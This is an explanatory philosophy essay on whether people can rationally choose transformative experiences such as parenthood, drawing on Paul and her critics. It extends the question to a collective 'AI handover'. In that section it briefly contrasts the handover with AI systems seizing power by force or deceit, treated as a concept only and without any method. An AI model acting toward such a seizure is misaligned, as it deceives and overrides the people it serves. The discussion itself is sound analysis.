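# Deciding on outcomes and moral reasons without knowing what the result will be like

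## Why not knowing what an outcome is like seems to block a rational choice

A transformative experience, as the philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term, teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes what she most cares about. The standard example is having a first child, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists war, emigration, bereavement and serious illness. Philosophers have applied the idea to personal identity, medical consent and religious conversion, but the best-known question is whether a person can rationally decide to have an experience when she cannot know beforehand what it will be like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that she cannot if she decides in the way most people think they should, by picturing the life ahead and asking whether she wants it. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014)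 extends the argument to other choices, such as a career or a cochlear implant. Whole societies may one day face a similar question about whether to give AI systems lasting authority over public matters.

### Expected value and the missing number

Paul takes her standard of rational choice from decision theory, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. For each act, the chooser lists the possible outcomes and judges how good and how probable each one is. She multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the products to get the act's expected value. She then picks the act with the highest expected value.

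A bet shows the arithmetic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a gambler can stake $100 on a football team with a 50% chance of winning. A win pays $105 on top of the stake. The expected value of betting, in dollars, is

0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50

Keeping the money has an expected value of zero, so a gambler who follows the rule bets.

Suppose the prize is a sealed box instead of $105, while the chance of winning is still one half and a loss still costs $100. If the contents are worth *v* dollars to the gambler, betting has an expected value of 0.5*v* − 50, which is above zero exactly when *v* is more than 100. If she knows that the box is worth between $150 and $500, she should bet, even though she doesn't know the exact figure. If she knows only that it is worth between $20 and $500, she also needs some idea of how likely the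 different figures are. If she knows nothing about *v*, she cannot use the rule to decide.

Paul compares a childless person thinking about parenthood to someone who cannot work out what winning a lottery would be worth because he does not know the prize. Her later *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) describes a "hole" in the model where the value of the experience would normally go. Her standard lets ordinary people use approximate values, such as a value known only within a range, and even overlook some outcomes. But she claims that the would-be parent cannot determine the value "with any degree of accuracy at all".

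Decision theorists also have rules for people who cannot say how probable the outcomes are. Under maximin, a person chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad, so the gambler would keep her $100. Under maximax, a person chooses the act whose best outcome is best. Paul points out that these rules still require ranking outcomes by their value. So a visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, cannot use maximin to choose between Vegemite and marmalade on the basis of taste.

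One might answer that the visitor can list two outcomes, "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". Paul replies that the visitor still would not know how intense the pleasure or disgust would be. This seems the weakest point in Paul's case against the alternative rules, since someone who knows that a taste would disgust her already knows that its value is negative.

### Mary and the first child

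Paul's reason for thinking that the number is missing comes from a thought experiment that Jackson (1986) used for a different purpose in *What Mary Didn't Know*. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact, including what light does to the eye and the brain. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson meant the case to refute physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts. Paul takes no side on that. Mary may have gained a new fact, a new ability or an old fact in a new form, but she could not have gained it in the room, because nothing she had experienced there was close enough to colour for her to work out what seeing red would be like.

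Paul then makes Mary more like the rest of us. Jackson's Mary has a finished neuroscience and might be able to work out from it which feelings the sight of red will set off in her. No actual chooser has such a science, so Paul takes it away. Mary is now ignorant in several ways at once. She does not know how red will look, so she does not know whether the sight will bring joy or terror, or what beliefs and desires it will cause. She cannot know what it will be like to have those feelings and desires. Even if someone assured her that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red is like. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know the value of what it will be like for her to see red. Paul calls this kind of value phenomenal value: the value of what it is like for someone to live through an outcome. (Her 2014 book says "subjective value".)

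Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, distinguish two kinds of ignorance in this description of Mary. Qualia-ignorance is not knowing what a particular experience is like, and which-ignorance is not knowing which of several possible experiences will occur. Mary has the first because she does not know what red looks like, and the second because she does not know whether seeing it will delight or frighten her. Dougherty and colleagues suspect that her which-ignorance is the main reason readers are persuaded that she cannot value the experience. That matters because probabilities are meant to handle which-ignorance, as they do for the gambler who does not know which team will win.

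Paul argues that a childless person is in the same position as Mary before she left the room. The childless person has never seen and touched her own newborn or gone through the exhaustion and strong emotion of the first months. Looking after a niece or babysitting for neighbours teaches her how to hold a baby, but Paul thinks these experiences are not similar enough to having a child, partly because they do not bring the hormonal changes that mothers and fathers undergo. A first child is therefore, like a first taste of Vegemite, an epistemically transformative experience, meaning one whose character a person cannot know before having it.

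For most people, having a first child is also personally transformative, meaning that it changes their core preferences or point of view. An experience can be transformative in one way but not the other. Tasting Vegemite for the first time, for example, is not personally transformative, and Paul allows that some people remain much the same after becoming parents, though nobody can be sure beforehand that they will. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, a summary of her book, Paul (2019) uses "transformative experience" without a qualifier only for experiences that are transformative in both ways.

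Personal transformation adds another difficulty, because it may change what the chooser values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cares little about sleep until an infant wakes her every few hours. Paul mentions sociological evidence of a larger change, in which people whose earlier preferences would have counted against parenthood come to value it once they have a child. Even if a person could forecast exactly how parenthood would feel, she would still have to decide whether to value it by her present preferences or her later ones.

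Someone who stays childless because she thinks she would dislike being a parent has no better grounds than someone who has a child because she expects to love being one, since neither can assign a value to life as a parent. Guessing correctly does not make either decision rational. Paul compares deciding on such a guess to taking the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash. That decision is irrational even if the reasoning from the belief is faultless.

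### The argument in five steps

Dougherty and colleagues reject the argument, but they state it in a form that covers any epistemically transformative experience. Their version is as follows, with "phenomenal value" in place of their "subjective value".

1. In some life decisions, parenthood among them, a person is considering an act that has some chance of giving her an epistemically transformative experience.
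2. If an experience would be epistemically transformative for her, she does not know beforehand what it would be like.
3. If she does not know what an experience is like, and the outcome consists in having that experience, she cannot rationally judge the outcome's phenomenal value for her.
4. If she cannot rationally judge that value, she cannot rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to that outcome.
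5. Therefore there are life decisions, parenthood among them, in which a person cannot rationally decide what to do.

The argument is valid, and premise 2 is true by definition, at least if "know" means "know completely". But premise 1 covers much more than it seems to. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that Mary, out of her room, is asked on her first date. If she thinks there is any chance that the date will eventually lead to parenthood, she must include parenthood in her calculation, and a tiny probability multiplied by an unknown value is still unknown. Nearly every decision has some unlikely outcome like this, so the argument is probably mistaken, because it would make it impossible to accept even a dinner invitation rationally.

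If the argument fails, it most likely fails at premise 3, which moves from what an experience is like to how valuable it is. Paul supports this premise by saying that what parenthood is like for you determines its phenomenal value. But one thing can determine another without being the only evidence for it. For example, the load a bridge can bear depends on its steel, but a driver who knows nothing about steel can learn the weight limit from a sign.

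Paul also resists road-sign evidence because of her view of authentic choice, according to Villiger's overview article *Transformative Experience* (2024), which shares its title with Paul's book. On that view, a person should find an outcome's phenomenal value by imagining herself living through it, which she can do only if she has had that kind of experience before. Even if she learned the correct value some other way, a choice based on it would not be authentic. So the dispute over premise 3 is about both whether other evidence of the value exists and whether a choice that relies on it can be authentic.

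Villiger also shows that Paul's problem depends on how one understands decision theory. Paul takes values and degrees of belief to be real mental states, and she uses the theory to guide deliberation as well as to evaluate the resulting choice. Many economists do neither. They take a person's choices to reveal her preferences, and they count a decision to have a child as rational so long as those preferences are consistent. Someone who uses the theory only to evaluate acts could call the decision rational even if the person made it for an irrelevant reason, provided that it maximised expected value. These two approaches avoid Paul's problem, but they offer little help to someone who is still deciding.

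Dougherty and colleagues find premise 4 highly plausible. It is for someone who decides entirely by what life will be like, but it is less plausible for someone who has other reasons. Bykvist's (2015) review of the 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, gives the example of a man who refuses to join a war because he thinks it unjust, and who need not form any view of what being a soldier is like. The replies to Paul therefore either dispute premise 3, by estimating the value from other evidence, or avoid relying on that value, by basing the choice on something else.

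### What Paul leaves out

Paul knows that people can have other reasons, and she limits her claim to allow for them. Her article describes a healthy, solvent couple who are asking only whether they want a child. She sets aside morality and the effects on the environment and the population because modern Western culture treats the decision as a personal one. People used to have children because they needed an heir or more hands for the farm, or because they had no contraception. Her argument gives no reason against deciding to have a child for the sake of an heir. Paul even grants that some readers may conclude that people should give moral considerations a larger role than they do.

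The book's argument is limited in the same way. According to Bykvist, Paul sets aside morality, virtue, mere happiness and objective values, but concedes that choices based on them could be rational. Objective values are the values an outcome has apart from how it feels, such as health, close relationships or independence. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, therefore present her conclusion as conditional on accepting what she regards as our culture's model of rational decision.

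Paul does not think that the condition makes the problem easy to avoid. A person who weighs objective value as well as phenomenal value still faces an unknown value, which Paul thinks may be large enough to outweigh everything she does know. The exception is swamping, where known reasons outweigh the unknown value whatever it turns out to be, as when someone is offered a large cash reward to taste Vegemite for the first time. In the book, Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovering what the new life is like, whether it proves good or bad.

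The 2014 book is a later work than the 2015 article, which had been available online since 2013 at the latest. Dougherty and colleagues note that the book also narrows the problem to high-stakes choices, where testimony conflicts and the experience is likely to change the chooser's core preferences. The taste of Vegemite is still an illustration in the book, but no longer a case in its own right.

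None of the five steps refers to stakes, and narrowing the problem does not repair premise 3. It does remove an easy way out, which is to treat the choice as a low-stakes gamble. A person can try an unfamiliar food and leave the rest if she dislikes it. Paul observes that nobody can do this with a child, and that even people who can reverse the act, such as an emigrant who goes home, may be unable to reverse its effects on them.

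### AI handover

In an AI handover, people deliberately give AI systems authority over collective decisions in a way they could not readily reverse. What the law forbids, how a state spends its taxes and when it goes to war are collective decisions because they bind a whole group. It is not a handover when a city lets software run its traffic lights but can switch the software off, or when a minister asks an AI system for advice and then decides for herself.

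In a seizure of power, unlike a handover, AI systems gain control by force or deceit, without people deciding to give it to them. People might end up in much the same condition either way, but in a seizure they make no choice that could be rational or irrational.

A gradual slide falls between the two. People delegate one matter after another, and each step looks reversible, but at some point the whole can no longer be reversed. The literature on transformative experience includes a similar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love can grow from a smile to a coffee to a dinner, with no step that transforms anyone, until after some decades the person has a life she could not have imagined at the start. Villiger reports a classification by the philosophers Carel and Kidd that fits these cases well. A transformative experience is voluntary if a person chooses it as such,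 involuntary if it follows from an act she chose without considering that it would transform her, and non-voluntary if it just happens to her. By that classification, a handover is voluntary, a slide is involuntary and a seizure is non-voluntary.

An AI handover resembles Paul's cases in being new. In one respect it is harder to judge in advance than parenthood, because people thinking about having children can at least ask parents, and nobody has lived under a handover. It is less clear whether a handover would be epistemically transformative in Paul's strict sense. Much of daily life under it might feel ordinary, and a good deal of the uncertainty would be which-ignorance about what the AI systems would decide. But Paul counts emigration to a country with a very different culture among her examples, and living under an authority that is not human could be at least as large a change.

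A handover might also change what people value, especially people who had grown up under it. Paul's book opens with an offer to become a vampire, which all the existing vampires recommend, and she asks whether the bite might have made them enthusiastic. If later generations approved of a handover, we could likewise ask whether growing up under it had caused their approval. A handover is also by definition hard to undo, like having a child or becoming a vampire.

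The differences arise because the choice is collective. Paul's chooser imagines her own future and asks whether she wants it, but a parliament or an electorate has no single point of view from which to do that, and its members would value the same outcome differently. Paul's demand for authenticity applies to one person deciding about her own life, and it is not clear what would satisfy it when millions decide together. A handover also binds people who did not choose it, including those who voted against it, those without a vote and those not yet born. Parenthood does this too, since no child agrees to be born, but Paul could leave that aside by treating the decision as mainly the parents' own affair. Nobody could reasonably treat a handover that way. A voter who supported one only because she thought she would enjoy living under it would have ignored most of what was relevant to the decision.

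## Estimating the value of an experience nobody can describe to you

The most direct reply to Paul is that people can judge how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Dougherty and colleagues make this reply in detail, disputing premise 3 of the five-step argument, which moves from not knowing what an experience is like to not knowing its value. They never appeal to rights or duties. They let Paul treat the choice as a question about what life will be like for the chooser, and claim that she can still rationally estimate how good it will be.

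### Character and value

Dougherty and colleagues distinguish what an experience is like from its value by observing that people can react differently to the same experience. Mary might prefer the taste of sugar to that of salt while her prison guard prefers salt, so tasting sugar is worth more to her than to him. This example is unlikely to persuade Paul because, as Chang (2015) notes in *Transformative Choices*, Paul's 2014 book treats a person's emotions and attitudes towards a sensation as part of what the experience is like. By that standard, Mary and the guard have different experiences when they taste sugar.

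Other examples in the paper do not have this weakness. Someone who has never given birth or spent a year in solitary confinement does not know what a long labour or that year is like, but can still tell that either would be bad to live through, even if labour is worth it for the sake of the child. Mary has had few chances to date in her room, but she has read enough novels to judge that it would be good to fall in love with someone who loved her back. These people know whether the experience would be good or bad, and have some idea of how good or bad, without knowing what it would be like.

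### Three sources of evidence

Testimony is the most obvious source of evidence about the value of such an experience. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, where customers undergo an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Entry is free, thousands have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but it would be rational for her to go in. Real cases of this kind mostly involve extreme pleasure or pain. A person who has never been tortured can learn from those who have that she should not accept torture for a couple of dollars.

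Paul argued that nobody can learn what having a child is like by listening to parents. Dougherty and colleagues agree, but they distinguish this from learning how parents value the experience. Someone who hears that Vegemite "tastes intensely salty" learns about its character but still has to work out whether she would like it. If she hears that an experience "is agony", she has a judgement of value that she can use directly.

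Behaviour is another source of evidence, even when the subject cannot speak. A dog on a beach bounds through the sand, fetches a ball from the sea and chases a seagull with his tail wagging. Anyone watching can tell that he is enjoying himself, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog. Similarly, Mary has never had a drink, but she could watch film of a laughing, affectionate drunk and conclude that he is having a good time. If she watched someone with severe depression eat less, sleep less and withdraw from friends, she could conclude that the experience is bad. Observation can also be used to check testimony, since a mother who insists that she loves every minute may not look as though she does.

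The last source is a person's own experience of similar things. Paul uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which Mary has never tasted Vegemite. Dougherty and colleagues reply that she can still know part of what the taste is like. If she reads that it is intensely salty and savoury, she can compare it with soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. If every such food has revolted her, she probably won't enjoy Vegemite. They also describe a childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children and watching them develop, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks. He has some grounds for expecting to value parenthood.

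The teacher's evidence is weaker than Mary's evidence about Vegemite. The children go home every afternoon, so he has learned least about the parts of parenthood that Paul thinks distinctive, such as the attachment to one's own newborn. Still, premise 3 rules out any rational judgement of an unfamiliar experience's value, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it, and the Mystery Closet seems to be one.

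### Which experience, and what it is like

The two kinds of ignorance in Paul's description of Mary can occur separately. A person about to walk home under a grey sky does not know whether she will get wet, but she knows what a wet walk and a dry walk are like. She has which-ignorance without qualia-ignorance. Dougherty and colleagues illustrate the opposite case by supposing that a bat has just one experience when it finds an insect by echolocation. We would be sure which experience the bat was having, but we would not know what it was like.

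They also find which-ignorance, or not knowing which outcome will follow, in Paul's later work. In her book, someone deciding whether to become a vampire cannot predict whether she will relish chicken blood or find it disgusting and crave human blood instead. Paul treats this as an obstacle to rational choice, but decision theory is meant to handle this kind of uncertainty.

Their simple durian case shows how the rule copes with both kinds of ignorance together. Mary reads that 50% of people who eat durian, a tropical fruit, quite like the taste and that the other 50% find it slightly nauseating. She does not know what durian tastes like or which group she will fall into, so she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Suppose that she values a mild pleasure at 2 and slight nausea at −2. The expected value of eating durian is then

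0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0

which is the same as the value of leaving it alone. Dougherty and colleagues say that Mary should refuse if she dislikes risk and should eat if she enjoys it, which is sensible advice for an even bet. If nausea bothers her more, say −4, the expected value falls to −1 and the rule advises her to refuse. She needs to know what mild pleasure and slight nausea are worth to her, and she has felt both before.

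Chang extends this reasoning to any experience that other people have already had. A table could list every human experience along with the types of response people have to it, such as thrill, boredom or emotional neutrality. Mary looks up seeing red and finds several of these types listed. She has been thrilled and bored before, so she knows that seeing red will resemble some experience she has already had, even if she can't say which. A childless person who looked up parenthood might find it under the same types as belonging to a family, keeping a pet and passing a kidney stone.

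A list of possible responses to an experience does not give their probabilities. Chang considers the case of Mike May, who lost his sight as a small child and had it partly restored by an operation in 1999, after 43 years of blindness. Chang asks why May could not have treated the experience of seeing as a gamble. Using invented figures, Chang supposes that seeing had a 50% chance of being thrilling for him, a 35% chance of being confusing and depressing, and a 10% chance of being frightening, with the remaining 5% unspecified.

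Chang does not put values on these responses, but it is easy to see how May could. Suppose that he values a thrilling experience at 10, a confusing and depressing one at −6 and a frightening one at −8, and that the unspecified remainder is worth *r*. The expected value of seeing is

0.5 × 10 + 0.35 × (−6) + 0.10 × (−8) + 0.05*r* = 2.1 + 0.05*r*

If blindness counts as zero on this scale, seeing has the higher expected value unless *r* is below −42, which is more than four times as bad as the thrill would be good. May can therefore choose without knowing what the remaining 5% contains, so long as he has reason to think it is not a catastrophe. Chang adds that if May is unsure how much a given response is worth to him, he can assign probabilities to its possible values too.

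With this method, May can value a new thrill only by comparing it with thrills he has had, so he will misjudge an experience much more intense than any of them. Parents often say their love for a new baby was much more intense than anything they had felt before. A childless person can believe them and raise her estimate, but she will be guessing by how much.

### When the evidence is thin or mixed

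Dougherty and colleagues also describe a less tidy, more realistic version of the durian case. Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting. Her pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her prison guards say it is no big deal either way. She does not know how much pleasure to associate with a "delicacy", how many people the guidebook's writers consulted, or whether the majority is 90%, 70% or 50.01%.

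Those three percentages can lead to different decisions. Suppose that enjoying durian is worth 1 to Mary and being disgusted by it is worth −2. If *p* is her probability of enjoying it, the expected value of eating it is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2. This is 0.7 if *p* is 90%, 0.1 if *p* is 70%, and about −0.5 if *p* is 50.01%. She should eat the fruit only if *p* is above two thirds, and she can't work out from the guidebook whether it is.

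Dougherty and colleagues accept that such evidence may be too sparse or messy for precise reasoning, and that evidence about parenthood often is. But they deny that this problem is special to new experiences, and illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Toothpaste is familiar, but it is hard to say how confident one should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers, though not Elga, conclude that a person with such evidence should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. That would revise decision theory for many ordinary cases, including durian and parenthood.

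Dougherty and colleagues concede two further difficulties, both about preferences. First, a person's preferences may be incommensurable, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. She may be sure that she would be happy with or without children, but in one life she would have the joy of watching a child grow, and in the other the freedom to pursue her own projects. If she found the two lives exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in the childless life should make her prefer it. If the salary leaves her as undecided as before, no pair of numbers can represent how she compares the two lives. Second, parenthood may change her preferences, and standard decision theory gives no guidance about how much the later ones should count.

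They argue that these difficulties are not special to new experiences either, since a person can have incommensurable preferences about things she has done many times, and can try something new without changing what she wants. They are probably right about preferences, but their claim is less convincing for sparse and messy evidence, because someone facing a new experience lacks the usual remedy of remembering what it was like. Someone who has eaten durian can ignore the guidebook, the pen pal and the guards, since she remembers whether she liked it. A person who has never had a child has no such memory and cannot try parenthood first. So even if sparse evidence is a familiar problem, the newness of an experience can be the reason the evidence is sparse and stays sparse until after the choice.

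Dougherty and colleagues concede that some life-changing decisions may be hard, or even impossible, to make rationally. Their reply therefore defeats Paul's general argument about unfamiliar experiences but does not show that any particular couple can rationally decide to have a child.

### Predicting the value from other facts

Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, offers one way to improve the evidence. Sharadin accepts much of Paul's view, including that the experience of having a child may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else about the decision. If so, Sharadin argues, prospective parents need to know only whether the experience will be positive or negative.

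What an experience is like for someone depends on the non-phenomenal facts about it (those other than how it feels) and on facts about her. Vegemite is very salty whoever eats it, so if one person enjoys it and another does not, the difference lies in them. Sharadin looks for "linking principles", general facts that connect these two sets of facts to how people respond. For example, "supertasters" have more numerous and more sensitive taste buds and are less likely to enjoy strong flavours, so a supertaster who has never eaten Vegemite can predict, though not with certainty, that she won't like it.

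Sharadin gives a similar example about parenthood. Psychologists have linked depression in parents, especially mothers, to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and parents of children with such disorders report more stress and lower well-being. Someone who knows she is depressed therefore has some reason to expect that having a child now would be a bad experience for her, though Sharadin allows that other facts about her could point the other way. The same reasoning explains why people who want advice about having children ask parents who resemble them in income or values.

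Paul might object that becoming a parent changes people, so what a person is like now is a poor guide to how she will respond afterwards. Sharadin replies that people can often predict the change too. Ordering catfish instead of trout transforms almost nobody, but it might transform someone who has always kept Jewish dietary law, which forbids fish without scales. Adopting a puppy may make a selfish man less selfish, but it won't make him selfless.

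On this account, imagining parenthood is useful even though a childless woman may be quite wrong about life with a baby. Whether she enjoys imagining it is evidence of her present attitude to having a baby, and that attitude will influence how she experiences parenthood.

Sharadin's linking principles are a partial, statistical version of the finished science that Paul removes from the story of Mary. They are enough to show that a person without that science can still form reasonable expectations. But knowing only whether an experience is likely to be good or bad may not be enough to make a choice. A woman who expects parenthood to be good may also expect a good life without children. To choose, she needs at least a rough idea of how the two compare, which is harder to get from facts about saltiness or depression.

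Chang's claim that we can give most new experiences a rough value has a similar gap. Part of Chang's evidence is that a childless person can know that having a child will be better than being boiled in hot oil. This refutes the claim that she can assign no value at all, but nobody faces that choice. A rough value is useful only if its range is narrow enough to compare with the alternatives a person actually has.

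### Paul's answers

Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul accepted, in personal communication, that Mary could rationally rely on testimony about value in the Mystery Closet and in the simple durian case. She maintained that there is a special problem where people differ widely over how good or bad an experience was. In her 2014 book, she also grants that you can know a shark attack would be horrible without having been through one, but she sets such cases aside to focus on experiences that people are not sure how they would respond to.

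Chang objects that this comes close to saying that nobody can value a transformative experience except when they can. If being eaten by a shark and having a first child are both epistemically transformative, but a person can evaluate only the first beforehand, something else must explain the difference. This is a strong objection to the 2015 argument as it stands. Paul can answer that the difference comes from variation in how people respond, but that moves her closer to Dougherty and colleagues, who attributed the problem to which-ignorance and mixed evidence.

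Another defence concerns how a person should decide, even if the evidence is good. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides not to have one solely because she knows that remaining childless will maximise her utility. Anne has always expected a child to make her miserable but has one solely because she knows that doing so will maximise hers. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because the women ignore their own preferences in favour of outside information. Dougherty and colleagues do not find Anne's decision bizarre. Her utility depends on whether her own preferences are satisfied, so in their view she has learned something new about what would satisfy them.

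They suspect that Paul confuses two meanings of "first-personal". A decision may be first-personal because the chooser imagines herself living through the outcome, or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. They connect authenticity only with aiming to satisfy one's own desires, which a person can do while relying on what others tell her. Chang makes a related point by imagining that Mary has an exact double who has seen red and reports that it is fine. Mary can take the report seriously and still decide that she would prefer not to risk it.

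Paul (2015), in *Transformative Choice*, replies to critics in the same journal volume and still limits her claim to choices based on what parenthood would be like. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, reports a fuller version of Paul's 2015 objection to outside evidence. On this account, a person who relies on a prediction drawn from other people suffers "epistemic alienation" because she is guided by an average person's values instead of her own. She also suffers "metaphysical alienation" from the person she would become, because predicting how much she will value a new life does not acquaint her with the person who will live it. Paul makes a similar point in her 2019 reply, writing that we lack an "internal guide" because these experiences are inaccessible to us.

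A person can be alienated in either way and still estimate the value accurately. So neither form of alienation is a successful objection to premise 3's critics, who claim only that people can estimate the value. Alienation matters to someone who thinks that a good decision about her own life must also come from her own understanding of it, and better evidence will not settle whether she is right.

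### Whether AI advice could fill the gap

A recommendation system can predict whether a viewer will like a film she has never seen, but Villiger argues that even a larger system, with more data than the mixed testimony we have, could not predict whether she will like being a parent. He assumes an AI system that has no biases and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so his objection does not depend on the faults of present systems.

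The main trouble is that the relevant data may not exist. To predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, a system can learn from records of which earlier prisoners did. To predict how much someone would value parenthood, it would need records of how much parents valued it, in units that she could translate into her own. Utilities are like temperatures, in that each person's scale has its own zero and its own size of unit. Converting a parent's figure *u* into a childless person's figure *v* requires a formula

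*v* = *au* + *b*

with two unknown numbers, *a* and *b*, and finding both takes two points at which the scales are known to match.

Suppose a parent rates an ordinary weekend at 20, falling in love at 60 and parenthood at 70, while a childless woman, using her own scale, rates the weekend at 1 and falling in love at 5. If they value weekends and love equally, the parent's ratings can be converted to her scale by multiplying by 0.1 and subtracting 1, which puts parenthood at 6. But someone would have to establish that they do value weekends and love equally, and Villiger thinks that such anchors do not seem to exist.

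Researchers could instead ask parents for verbal ratings, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". Villiger considers this more practical but imprecise. The steps between ratings may not be equal, different people may mean different things by the same words, and liking an outcome is only part of its value. But the reports about durian are imprecise in the same way, and Mary still made a sensible choice using them. A rough estimate of the value of parenthood is therefore still possible.

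A system might also infer preferences from what people choose, as film recommendation systems do, without estimating values. Villiger replies that this is pointless for transformative choices, because if parents did not know the value of parenthood when they chose it, their choice is no evidence of that value.

Villiger then considers a proposal from medical ethics. Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a system could predict what an incapacitated patient would want by combining data about similar patients with the patient's own emails and social media posts. A similar system could use a woman's diary or the number of baby videos she watches to predict how she would value parenthood. Villiger argues that her personal data would only place her more exactly in a group of similar people, and that the prediction would still rest on how that group valued parenthood. If the system relied instead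 on a pattern in her own life, such as a habit of writing warmly about things she later enjoys, the pattern would come from her own values but not from her values about parenthood.

This dilemma seems stronger as an objection to whose values the prediction uses than as an objection to its accuracy. Doctors' forecasts also rely on similar patients, and we do not usually reject them because they are based on other people's recoveries. Villiger anticipates this objection and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the predictions are accurate. Even then, the chooser would be a stranger to her future self, and he doubts that chatting with a "digital twin", an AI model made to imitate her as a parent, would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her. His strongest point is that no prediction, however good the data, can settle how much weight she should give to her present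 preferences and how much to her later ones, because that is a question about what she ought to do.

### Capacities no human has exercised

Chang allows one exception to the claim that people can value new experiences in advance. It covers experiences that consist solely in using a basic capacity that humans in general have never exercised. A basic capacity is one that does not derive from others, and plausible examples are sight, hearing and the ability to respond to reasons. Chang's example of the exception is teletransporting oneself by thought alone, and becoming a vampire would probably count as well. There would be no human testimony about such an experience, and the table of human responses would have no entry for it. The exception does not cover a deaf person who gains hearing and listens to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Hearing is new to her, but other people have always used it, so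 she has their testimony and the table.

Life under AI rule does not seem to fall under this exception, unless the rulers also altered human minds or gave people new senses. People would still work, obey laws, pay taxes and complain about officials. They know from existing governments what it is to feel protected, ignored, resentful or afraid, so they could list likely responses much as Mary does when she looks up red. But that is not enough for a useful estimate. Nobody has lived under a handover, so of Dougherty and colleagues' three sources, only similar experiences remain. People ruled by a distant empire or an unelected bureaucracy may offer the nearest comparison, but those rulers were human, and it is hard to say how much that difference matters. A citizen who tried to repeat May's calculation could list the thrilling, depressing and frightening possibilities, but she would have very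 little evidence for the percentages. On Chang's account she could still have a rough value for life under AI rule, but its range might well be too wide for her to decide whether to support AI rule.

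## Goods that do not depend on how life feels

Even after collecting testimony and making careful comparisons, a person may be able to estimate the phenomenal value of an unfamiliar life only within a wide range. Several of Paul's critics reply that she can often still choose rationally by relying on objective values. She can judge what independence or achievement is worth, and how likely a choice is to bring it, before she knows what it is like to have it.

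### What Mike May could know before he could see

Chang returns to Mike May and the operation on his eyes. This time she grants Paul, for the sake of argument, that May cannot know what seeing is like and cannot assign it any phenomenal value. He still knows of goods that sight could bring him: greater intimacy with his wife and children, less dependence on other people for everyday tasks, and deeper and more varied ties with strangers. She thinks he can use these to give sight a rough overall value.

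She weighs objective goods together with phenomenal value, rather than claiming that they override it as a right might override a gain in welfare. But she thinks the objective goods are so much larger that the unknown feeling can only move the total within a limited range. Suppose, for illustration, that sight is worth 50 to May in objective goods and that the feeling of seeing could add or subtract at most 10. The overall value then lies between 40 and 60. If the feeling could add or subtract 200, the value could lie anywhere between −150 and 250, and it would be unclear whether sight was good for May overall. The argument therefore depends on the feeling mattering much less than the objective goods.

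Chang says much the same about having a child, which can enrich a parent's life, strengthen a family and bring a valuable human being into the world. She allows that a sumptuous meal may be different, because if most of its value lies in how it tastes, someone who cannot value the taste cannot value the meal.

She says May can know that sight is better than a hot poker in the eye, but that comparison is no more useful than the one with boiling oil, because his actual alternative was the life he already had. By her own account, that life included several downhill skiing records, a job with the CIA and the invention of a GPS system for blind people. He needed to know whether sight would add more to such a life than it would take away.

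He could easily have been wrong about that. Chang reports that after the operation May struggled, mostly successfully, to do what sighted people do without thinking, and found it hard to hold a conversation while looking at the other person. A blind man might well have expected sight to make talking to strangers easier. So there can be which-ignorance about objective goods too, since May could be sure that social ties are good without being sure that an operation would improve his. He would also have had few cases from which to estimate the probabilities.

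Intimacy is also a weaker example than independence, because it seems to consist partly of feeling. Whether May can read his own post without help does not depend on what reading feels like. It is harder to see how he could become closer to his wife if neither of them felt any closer. Paul could fairly say that some of the value of intimacy is itself phenomenal value.

### The demon's tricks

Chang tries to separate the badness of a feeling from the harm it does. In her example, having a child would make your life go much better, but an evil demon interferes with your brain so that you experience parenthood as drudgery. If the experience is accurate, your life really does contain drudgery, which is objectively bad. She therefore makes the experience false, like a dream or a hallucination, to find out how much the feeling matters by itself. She thinks that it then matters much less, and that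 someone choosing for the sake of her own well-being could still give parenthood a rough value.

In a crueller version, the demon makes parenthood feel like torture. Chang accepts that this would matter even if the experience were false, just as nightly nightmares would make a life worse. She says this is because the torture damages the person's well-being, which makes it an objective harm. She then supposes that God immediately removes the experience from the person's life, so that no harm follows from it. Only the intrinsic badness of the feeling remains, and she finds it strange to think that this could prevent anyone from valuing a choice that will make their life much better.

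A reader who thinks that feelings matter in themselves will object that God can prevent the after-effects, but if the torture happened, someone still went through it. Two operations might have the same result, but in one the patient has an anaesthetic, while in the other she is awake and in agony, then takes a drug that erases every memory of it. Almost everyone would choose the anaesthetic, although the operations differ only in how they feel at the time.

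The same reader can object to the previous step. If torture harms well-being largely because of how it feels, then a person who cannot tell whether a new life will be agonising cannot tell how much of this harm it contains, even if the harm is objective. Chang also stipulates that the child will make the person's life much better, which is what a real chooser is trying to find out. Her drudgery case is more convincing than her torture cases, since it is plausible that a person should not give up a very good life because it seems dull to her. But that is a reason to give mild feelings little weight, and Paul is worried about feelings that may not be mild.

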